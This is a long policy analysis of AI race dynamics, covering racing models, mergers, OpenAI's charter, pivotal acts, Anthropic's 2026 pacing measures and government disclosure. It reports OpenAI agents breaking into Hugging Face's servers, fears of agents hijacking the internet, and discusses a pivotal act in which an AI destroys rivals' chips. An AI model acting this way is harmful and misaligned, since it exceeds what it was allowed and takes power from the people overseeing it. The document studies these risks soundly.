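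| Chance each month that the rival deploys first | Risk from the rival's AI | Whole months worth waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 10% | 6 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 20% | 10% | 3 |

The numbers are invented, but waiting at least a month is worthwhile in every row, even when the rival is close and twice as dangerous. The first month of checking reduces the risk most. The argument about rivals therefore supports limiting the wait but gives little reason to skip it. That argument becomes stronger if checking does little to reduce the risk, and the 2026 results on monitoring should make a developer worry that this is the case.

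The assumption about the rival's AI also makes waiting look worse than it is, as it did in Magma's case. If a developer never gives up any of its lead, the lead may bring in customers and influence, but the company's AI is no safer than if it had been level with its rivals all along.

The developer may also be wrong about who is more careful. In a simple model by Lifland and Siegmann, the rival has three quarters as many resources for alignment as the leading company. After testing its own AI, the leader still has about a 30% chance of concluding that the rival's would be better. Luck matters as well as effort, so a company that has tested its AI honestly may have reason to let the other go first.

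Stopping can also influence others. Clymer argues that officials are more likely to believe a warning from a company that has given up its position, because otherwise they may suspect it of trying to slow down the leader. One reader of the plan guessed that if the leading company shut down after a dangerous incident and called for help, there was perhaps a 15% chance that the other important developers and governments would listen, but expected them to ignore a company that was behind. This is one person's guess, but it suggests that the leading company would have the most influence by stopping, even though it would also have the most to lose.

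Leaders under pressure can always find a reason to wait another week or to stop waiting today. Hobbhahn recommends that they agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause, and then look for it. They could also set a date for the next decision and have someone outside the project check their estimate of the rival's progress. Otherwise, the people who most want to deploy may be the ones who judge both how dangerous the AI is and how close the rival has come.

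Outsiders would probably see little of this. A delayed release could mean careful testing, a shortage of chips or a decision to keep the model secret. It would be a better sign if the company had given outside evaluators early access to the model, or published a problem it could have quietly trained away. Outsiders could learn most from a company that announced in advance what result would make it stop, and then stopped when it got that result.

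## What to do about rivals

However carefully a developer tests its own AI, a rival could cause a catastrophe with a different one. The developer can race to stay ahead, make a deal or merge with the rival, slow down and ask others to follow, or use its AI to stop rivals. It can also switch from one approach to another, for example by racing until it is far enough ahead to offer a deal from a strong position.

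Each choice makes sense only if the developer believes certain things, as the table shows. The entries are inferences.

| Choice | What the developer must believe | How it can go wrong | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | The rival will go ahead whatever happens, its AI would be more dangerous, and finishing first would end the danger | Both cut safety work, and the winner's AI causes the catastrophe | Shorter gaps between models, less testing, warnings about the rival |
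| Make a deal or merge | The rival will keep its word or can't hide a breach, and the law allows the deal | The rival cheats, talks take longer than the lead lasts, or one merged company gains too much power | Merger filings, shared safety standards, rivals buying each other's shares |
| Slow down and ask others to follow | Others will respond, or the time gained is worth a lost lead | Nobody follows, and a less careful company takes over | A delay announced in advance, with a reason and a length |
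| Use the AI to stop others | The AI is powerful enough to do it and safe enough to trust with it | The AI does something worse, or a government treats the attempt as an act of war | Perhaps nothing until it happens |

### A model of the race

The best-known mathematical model of this situation comes from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

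- The number of teams, n.
- Each team's capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more to the result than cutting corners.
- Each team's safety, s, which it chooses. It runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Each team's score, c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
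- Enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. At full enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team then picks the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

#### Two hostile teams that know where they stand

Suppose one team is three months ahead of its rival, both teams know this, and the enmity between them is at its maximum. Suppose also that taking every precaution would delay a team by ten months.

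1. The leader plans to take half the precautions, which costs it five months. It would now finish two months behind a rival that took none.
2. The rival can win by taking slightly less than a fifth of the precautions. This gives it a nearly 20% chance of success and a disaster otherwise. It accepts, because the leader's success would be worth nothing to it.
3. The leader cuts its precautions to stay in front, and the rival cuts its own again.
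4. They stop when the leader takes three tenths of the precautions. The rival could then draw level only by taking none at all, which would make a disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain.

The leader wins with a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of disaster, because its level of safety can be no greater than its lead. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' general result, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to complete safety. If the rival thought the leader's success half as good as its own, the leader could take 60% of the precautions, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%. If the two teams were level, neither would take any precautions.

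#### More teams and more knowledge

The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas. It assumes that the most capable team possible is ahead of the least capable by twice as much as full precautions would set a team back (µ = 2).

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
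| 2 | Full | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | Full | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | Half | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | Half | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams raise the risk because each has a smaller chance of winning, so a careful team has less to lose by risking a victory it probably won't get. When information is public, more teams also mean that the runner-up is usually closer to the leader.

More surprisingly, disaster tends to become more likely as teams learn more about their positions. A team that knows nothing about its own position can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, so it often isn't worth the risk. A team that knows only that it is weak may cut safety, but a stronger and more careful team will usually beat it, so disaster is likely mainly when every team is weak. If all the teams know one another's positions, the leader will cut safety whenever another team is close behind, which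 happens more often than every team being weak.

The rule has exceptions. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is only 0.5, the risk with two teams is lower when they know everything (67%) than when each knows only its own capability (78%). If enmity is 0.5, µ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five slightly lowers the risk, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to come first.

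The model gives a developer a reason to keep its progress secret. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also damage the trust that an agreement needs. METR's work at Anthropic raises the same problem, because both the public and Anthropic's rivals learned from it that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The model leaves out governments and customers, and its race happens only once. It also leaves out that real developers don't know how much safer another month would make their system, and that some safety work makes a product better and easier to sell. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts. The model is more useful for policy, where it suggests that developers can lower the risk by merging, by disliking each other less, and by choosing methods in which recklessness brings little advantage.

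### Whether a shared catastrophe stops the race

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a big danger of an AI catastrophe would not make everybody stop, although the catastrophe would hurt the developer as well as everyone else. The paper uses a branch of finance that deals with when to make an investment that can't be undone. The possibility of a serious mistake is normally a reason to wait, but Tan finds that this reason disappears when both sides suffer equally from the mistake, whoever makes it.

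To use invented numbers, suppose that whoever deploys AGI first gains 100 and the other side gets nothing. Suppose also that either side's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which both sides lose 1,000.

- If the developer deploys first, it can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120.
- If it waits and the rival deploys, it can expect 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Deploying is better by 80, even though both sides would be better off, at zero, if neither deployed. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the results would be −1,920 for deploying and −2,000 for not deploying. The difference would still be 80, because the loss from the catastrophe appears in both sums and cancels out. Tan calls the range of conditions in which rational players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects the race to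 continue after a smaller disaster that served as a warning, because the prize for winning would remain.

The calculation assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the developer waits. If the rival might not, the loss from a catastrophe no longer cancels out. In the example, the developer should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to deploy. If the loss is 10,000, that threshold rises to 96%. A worse catastrophe therefore gives the developer a stronger reason to wait, unless it is almost sure the rival will deploy.

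Tan also differs here from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model covers the time before a race begins, when each side can still choose whether to cooperate, while the suicide region appears once the other side is already racing.

#### The case that racing serves no one

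*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing isn't in anyone's interest, including the likely winner's. The paper is mainly about countries, but much of its argument also applies to companies.

They begin with how supporters of racing see the choice. The numbers only rank the outcomes, with the developer's result listed first and the rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
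|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this table leaves out most of the harm from racing. They list five ways powerful AI could lead to catastrophe: takeover by a misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls an aligned one, a war to stop a rival from getting powerful AI, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. These depend on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to consider the others. Racing makes them worse because it leaves less time for caution.

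Suppose these risks cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and the value of both racing from 2 to 1. The developer now does better to hold back if the rival holds back (3 against 2.5) and to race if the rival races (1 against 0). Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so reassurance and inspection become very useful.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, and that a developer can influence what its rival does. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given. The two papers therefore disagree more about how the rival will behave than about the logic. A developer should find out what its rival would really do before using either argument, and remember that the rival is also watching whether it races.

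*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That doesn't help much if the nearest rival is another American company, as it is for Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage

In Tan's model, the side that comes second gets almost nothing, because the model assumes that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. If AGI doesn't provide one, coming second is much less frightening. If the side that comes second in the example above gets 80 instead of nothing, the developer should deploy only if it is more than 88% sure that the rival will, up from 60%.

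The argument that AGI would be decisive starts with AI speeding up research on better AI, which could make a small lead grow. Faster research then brings a richer economy and better weapons, and the side with the better weapons can force the others to give in.

How much of an advantage a lead gives depends on how fast technology is progressing. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, which would rarely decide a war between large countries. If progress were 100 times as fast as usual, the same lead would be worth 25 years, which might be enough to decide one.

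There are several reasons to doubt the last steps. A new weapon has to be designed, procured and produced, and AI can't speed up all of these stages equally. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. A country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to dominate. Others think spies would soon remove any advantage.

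Leads in AI have also been short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the gap in benchmark scores between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. These figures don't show how far apart the two countries' unreleased models were, or how long a lead would last once AI did most of the research.

The United States' nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a partial comparison. It did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, but the United States had few bombs at first and did not try very hard to use its monopoly to prevent this. A developer with AGI might face fewer practical limits, or might be just as reluctant.

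A company would also have to use its AI to gain power over others while still depending on a state for electricity, courts and protection. It is therefore much easier to imagine the company gaining a decisive advantage over a rival company, which would lose its customers and staff, than over the world.

Until AGI exists, nobody can settle whether the winner of the race to build it will take everything. The belief that it will can be dangerous even if it is wrong, since a government that fears permanent defeat may attack first. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. A developer that tells investors or officials that the winner will take everything makes an attack more likely.

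### Deals, mergers and OpenAI's promise

In the racing model, a merger reduces danger because it leaves fewer teams and because the people in the merged company no longer mind each other's success. When each team knows only its own capability, the table of disaster risks gives 67% for five fully hostile teams and 33% for two.

Sharing the prize can help even if rivals don't merge. Tan proposes windfall clauses, in which companies agree in advance to share exceptionally large profits. If both sides in the earlier example received 50 whoever went first, each could expect −160 whether it or its rival deployed first, so going first would bring no advantage.

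Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AI pay for the damage. The suicide region disappears once this liability reaches twice the loss to each side, which is the total loss in a two-player race. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and after a bad enough one there would be no court to order payment. Tan accepts that nobody could enforce the penalty afterwards, but argues that it would still deter a developer, because the developer can't know whether its accident would be survivable.

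Deals between rivals can also break competition law. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Tan finds that verifying a deal slows the race during development but causes instability at the final stage, when one side might break away. A developer that wants a deal should therefore try to get one before either side thinks it could win within weeks.

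Leading companies have considered a merger at least once. In November 2023, after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about combining the two companies, and Anthropic declined. The idea came up because OpenAI was in crisis, and the talks ended within days.

#### The charter

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its April 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety.

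The promise is attractive in theory. In the racing model, a team that would rather help the leader than beat it has an enmity close to zero, and the leader no longer has to cut its precautions to stay ahead of that team.

However, OpenAI decides for itself whether the other project shares its values, how close that project is to AGI, and whether OpenAI is closer. A company never has to act if it thinks it is ahead or that its rival is careless, and rivals in a race tend to think each other careless.

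The charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, so the company had not formally dropped the promise by then, but nothing it did in 2026 suggests it was acting on that promise. If any rival met the conditions, it was probably Anthropic, which publishes detailed safety reports and which Karpf described in September as beating OpenAI at its own game. In April, OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic was short of computing power. In September, OpenAI said it had built its automated research intern, and it was still aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not ahead, or not likely enough to succeed within two years. The charter allows that reply, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to build AGI.

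### Using the AI to stop others

A pivotal act is a single act that stops others from building dangerous AI, or delays them long enough to matter. The idea is most closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he gives the example of an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He uses it to show how large the act would have to be, and adds that he wouldn't want a developer to do this.

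The case for a pivotal act starts from the number of developers. Suppose ten organisations can each build dangerous AI, and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 40%. If the most careful of them reduces its own risk to zero, the total falls only to 37%, so somebody also has to reduce the risk from the other nine. Supporters add that an AI built for one limited job might be easier to make safe than an AI that runs the world, and that doing this job could give people years to solve alignment properly.

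Governments could do some of this by law, and Karnofsky's imaginary agency would ask them to try. Yudkowsky doubts they would act in time. He also thinks any AI capable of a pivotal act would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

That belief leads to a serious objection. An AI that can find and destroy chips in every country can do almost anything else. The developer would have to trust it completely, in a hurry, and without having tried anything similar. A developer that could make such an AI safe would already have solved most of the problem that the act is supposed to give people time to solve.

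The researcher Andrew Critch raises a different objection in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), arguing that a company does harm merely by planning such an act, long before it can carry it out. Others will trust a company less if they think it intends to shut them down by force, and will have more reason to race it. In the racing model's terms, the plan raises everyone's enmity. Critch would rather see many people and institutions bring about the same result together, for example after developers have shown them convincing evidence of danger.

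The act would also be a crime, and if it damaged property in another country, that country might respond with military force. If it succeeded, one company could decide what everyone else may build, and that company could be wrong about who is careless.

Some uses of AI fall between a pivotal act and doing nothing, such as the defensive work in the second phase of Karnofsky's nearcast, or giving governments better ways to check compliance with an agreement. These uses don't require a decisive strategic advantage or a secret plan, but they don't stop a determined rival, so a developer that relies on them accepts some risk from others.

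No company has said it plans a pivotal act, but a developer that did plan one would have good reason to hide it. The arguments for and against such an act come from hypothetical scenarios.

### What players do in simulation games

Researchers use role-playing games to study a race to AGI because they can't watch real leaders in one. In *Intelligence Rising*, the best-documented of these games, teams play governments and AI companies over several imaginary years. They decide what research to fund, what to build and whom to work with, and facilitators work out the results.

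Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe what the facilitators learned in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). It covers 43 games over four years. Several kinds of behaviour recurred:

- Players raced, and the races made the imaginary world less stable.
- Players made international agreements, but often had trouble keeping them.
- Cybersecurity mattered a great deal to how the AI race went.
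- The interests of companies and their governments were hard to bring into line.
- An unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game completely.

The organisers also report that good endings almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. This fits the racing models but doesn't independently confirm them, because game designers know those models and write the rules. If the rules reward the first team to reach a technology, the players will try to be first.

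The findings are also the facilitators' impressions, not counts of what happened in each game. Even with counts, we could learn little about rare events from 43 games, because something that never happened in any of them could still happen in about 7% of such games. The players lose nothing if the world ends in the game, so they may take more risks than real leaders, or be more willing to give up a lead that earned them no money.

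The games are better at showing what people overlook. A player with a sensible plan for an agreement may find that nobody has thought about how to check compliance, or that a theft has removed the other side's reason for wanting it. A developer's executives could rehearse with a game like this, taking the roles of their own rivals and officials, and learn which of the calls they expect to make in the final month would go unanswered. Their choices in the game would still be poor evidence of what they would do with their own company.

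### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei thought slowing down AI was basically impossible, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Puel (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's essay of 12 September, in which he called for companies to slow the rate at which models become more capable.

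Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, he was alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, no better aligned but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

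He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot more from today's models, which can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks.

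The essay has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to letting evaluators in. Puel describes this as the first time a leading developer had promised such measures on its own, but calls the measures modest. An evaluator can report that a company is going too fast, but reporting it doesn't slow the company down.

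#### What Anthropic did next

On 30 November, Amodei announced measures that did slow Anthropic's work. If a new model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. It had also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

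Six weeks is three quarters of a two-month lead, but the loss is probably smaller because research on new methods can continue while pre-training is paused. The pause is better evidence than an essay because Anthropic gave up time that a rival could use. It did so within weeks of selling shares to the public, when investors had reason to want the next model soon.

The 14-day wait is less impressive. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, though he says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop. Häggström imagines that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90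 days would add 12 to 18 months.

One advantage of a fixed wait is that it matters more as progress speeds up. A 14-day wait adds about 8% to the time for a generation that takes six months, but nearly half for one that takes a month. It would also limit Anthropic to 26 generations a year, each using the last, which rules out the unlimited growth in the simple model of feedback. With the longer waits, the limit would be four to six.

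But older models can continue the research during those two weeks. The wait starts when training ends, which leaves open what the company may do with an unfinished version. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it can drop the promise.

#### Whether others follow

In his November essay, Amodei still says that a pause is neither possible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a slower pace overall. Until such a law exists, he relies on a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a careful practice is possible and its competitors copy it.

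For example, when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and it covers practices that help with recruitment. Rivals may be less likely to copy a company that gives up months of progress.

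*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises a deeper problem. Amodei admits that the method works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to be careful. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's level of care is far too low. The objection is strong because the benefit depends on how good the leader's safety work is, while the field speeds up either way.

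OpenAI's leaders have said similar things. Pachocki, its chief scientist, had already called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, but did not commit the company to a particular limit. Altman responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, as did Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business.

Later that month, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. It provides for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting companies police themselves. The agreement did not require OpenAI to slow down.

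Altman's support for pacing has so far committed OpenAI to nothing. Matching Anthropic's wait would delay each new OpenAI model by two weeks. A company that won't wait two weeks when its rival already has is unlikely to wait months when AGI is close.

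## What to tell governments and the public

A developer that wants its rivals to wait, or wants a government to make them wait, has to give a reason. That may mean revealing how close it is to AGI, which could speed up the race or lead officials to take over the project. Secrecy is also risky, because nobody outside the company can prepare for a model they haven't heard about, and people who later learn of the secret will have less reason to believe what the developer says next.

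### What the developer could disclose, and to whom

The developer has four main things to disclose: that AGI is near, what the model can do, how staff made it, and what has gone wrong. The table pairs each of these with four audiences, and its entries are inferences.

| Information | Audience | Gain | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Its own government | Officials can prepare, and may offer electricity or protection from spies | They take over the project or start a race with another country |
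| AGI is near | Rivals | They may agree to a deal while there is time | They cut safety work to catch up |
| AGI is near | Outside assessors | Someone independent can check the forecast | The news leaks |
| AGI is near | The public | Voters, workers and other countries can respond | Panic, a race, or a false alarm that makes people ignore the next warning |
| What the model can do | Its own government | Officials can protect whatever the model could attack | The army or the spy agencies want to use it |
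| What the model can do | Rivals | They know what to test their own models for | They learn that the result is possible |
| What the model can do | Outside assessors | They may find dangers that staff missed | More people have access to a dangerous system |
| What the model can do | The public | People can repair weaknesses and debate how to use the model | Criminals learn what to try |
| How staff made it | Its own government | Officials can judge how soon others will succeed | Spies have one more place to steal from |
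| How staff made it | Rivals | They can copy the safety methods | The lead disappears |
| How staff made it | Outside assessors | They can look for flaws and hidden loyalties in the training | An assessor may later work for a rival |
| How staff made it | The public | Researchers everywhere can look for mistakes | Anyone with enough chips can copy it |
| What went wrong | Its own government | Officials can investigate and warn others | They restrict the model |
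| What went wrong | Rivals | They can avoid the same failure | They use it to win customers |
| What went wrong | Outside assessors | They can check the cause and the repair | They publish an embarrassing report |
| What went wrong | The public | Other companies come under pressure to fix similar problems | Lawsuits, lost customers and calls for new rules |

The method for building AGI is the most dangerous thing to share, because nobody can take the knowledge back. A report of what went wrong mostly hurts the developer, so a responsible developer should share its failures readily, though it will often be tempted to hide them. OpenAI published a report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face and admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That incident and others had already prompted some technology and government leaders to renew their calls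 for curbs on AI.

A private warning may leak. Suppose 40 officials know that AGI is near, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the news in any month. The chance of a leak is then about 33% in the first month and 70% within three months. If only five officials know, the chance is about 5% in the first month and 14% within three. But five officials can't do much to prepare a country, and they may all work for the same agency.

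#### When a warning starts a project

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Leo Szilard had largely drafted. It warned that an extremely powerful new kind of bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was already interested. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began by giving researchers $6,000. The United States started its large bomb project only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical. In 1945, Szilard petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without warning.

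Szilard's warning helped start a state project, but slowly, and he had no control over the result. A developer close to AGI could show officials a working model along with its warning, so they might act within weeks. But the developer would also be telling them that a sprint could succeed, and Levin and Maas expect that belief to set off a race between governments.

Stix and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell the government about its internal models in exchange for energy and better security. They recommend that the developer write a document on each highly advanced model before staff start using it, covering capabilities, tests and safety measures, and share it with selected employees and agencies. They also recommend that the developer plan with governments for emergencies. This kind of trade is easier to arrange a year before AGI than a month before, when officials may see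 no reason to bargain.

### The forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state takeover in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

The forecast rests on three arguments. A start-up can't protect its weights and methods from a determined foreign intelligence service. Superintelligence would matter so much to military power that no government would leave it to a private company. And a state has courts, elections and a military chain of command, while a chief executive with superintelligence might answer to nobody.

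Aschenbrenner thought the companies might cooperate more or less voluntarily, working with the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon. He did not expect the government simply to confiscate them. The table compares the main parts of his forecast with events up to early December 2026.

| Part of the forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Alarming new capabilities make officials take AGI seriously | Largely true, mainly because of hacking and code-breaking |
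| The leading companies join one national effort | No. They still compete, although they cooperate on some security problems |
| A few hundred top researchers move to a secure site | No, but officials have considered security clearances for one kind of research |
| Congress pays for enormous amounts of computing power | No. Investors, lenders and customers pay |
| The state controls what happens to the most powerful models | Partly. It has limited who may use some of them |

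The forecast period has a year or two left, and a project could begin quickly. But so far, the government has gained some control over the companies without taking on their costs or protecting their model weights.

Aschenbrenner also thought a government project would be good, or at least better than the alternatives. Security is the strongest of the three arguments, because companies are years away from being able to defend against the most capable states. The accountability argument is weaker, because a secret project under a president may face less scrutiny than a company whose staff can resign and talk to reporters.

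### What the US government did in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It set up a clearinghouse where companies could share software weaknesses, and called for a framework under which developers would let the government review their leading models. The government can get access up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis Lawfare published in October.

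Both parts were voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not lawfully have required a licence without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used existing export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market, as Lee (2026) describes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Export controls limit what foreigners may receive. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but Americans lost access as well. Anthropic could offer the models again on 1 July.

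On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's case, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, OpenAI called this the best way to work towards wider access but did not want it to become the "long-term default".

When Trump signed the order, a contributor to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme would be compulsory in practice, and later took these two cases as confirmation. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the government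 intervenes in particular companies without clear rules.

Safety may not have been the only motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over limits on the military use of Claude, and suggests that the withdrawal may have been partly a punishment. No similar feud preceded the treatment of OpenAI, so punishment is less likely to be the whole explanation. Still, a developer can't be sure that officials will use what it tells them only to reduce danger.

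#### How this changes the developer's choices

The two actions concerned models that companies were selling or about to sell. If a developer keeps AGI for its own researchers, officials have nothing to take off the market, so controls on release give it another reason to keep its best model internal. Controls may also make the developer less frank, because its staff have a reason to describe a model's hacking skills cautiously if a candid description could lose the company weeks of sales.

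The government can also restrict internal use. Under American export rules, giving a foreign employee controlled technology can count as an export even if the employee works in California. A strict order could therefore stop some of a developer's researchers from working on its best model, perhaps when it needs them most.

A developer can reduce the uncertainty by asking officials in advance what they would do with a given finding. Their answers may not bind anyone, particularly if the rules are secret. But the developer would at least learn which agency expects to decide and whether the agencies agree.

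### The cryptography findings

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide whom to tell about dangerous weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company's researchers had discovered weaknesses separately, with help from its unreleased models. Cryptography keeps messages, passwords and bank transactions secret. The weaknesses were in its mathematics, so they had existed all along.

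Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very common encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could explain both in detail without helping criminals.

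#### Who knew first

This time the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had done so promptly and had consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

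On 2 December, the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects the government's own, and two other agencies told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice the same day, as Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Other firms therefore probably knew before the public too.

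#### What they withheld

Neither the companies nor the agencies named the weak algorithms. The companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their public and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

A company with rivals has reason to withhold the dates, because outsiders who knew when a model first found the weaknesses could estimate how capable it was and how long the company had kept it internal. But without the dates, nobody outside the company can check whether "promptly" meant a day or two months.

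The advice gave away some of the secret. The NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, compared those methods and inferred that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects this and other guesses from well-connected experts, which may be wrong. A developer that warned people about AGI would face the same difficulty, because useful advice on what to protect would give people clues about what the model can do.

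#### How agencies responded

The official messages were hard to reconcile. The three American agencies said jointly that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA alone called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The NSA also urged the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics, which should withstand future quantum computers.

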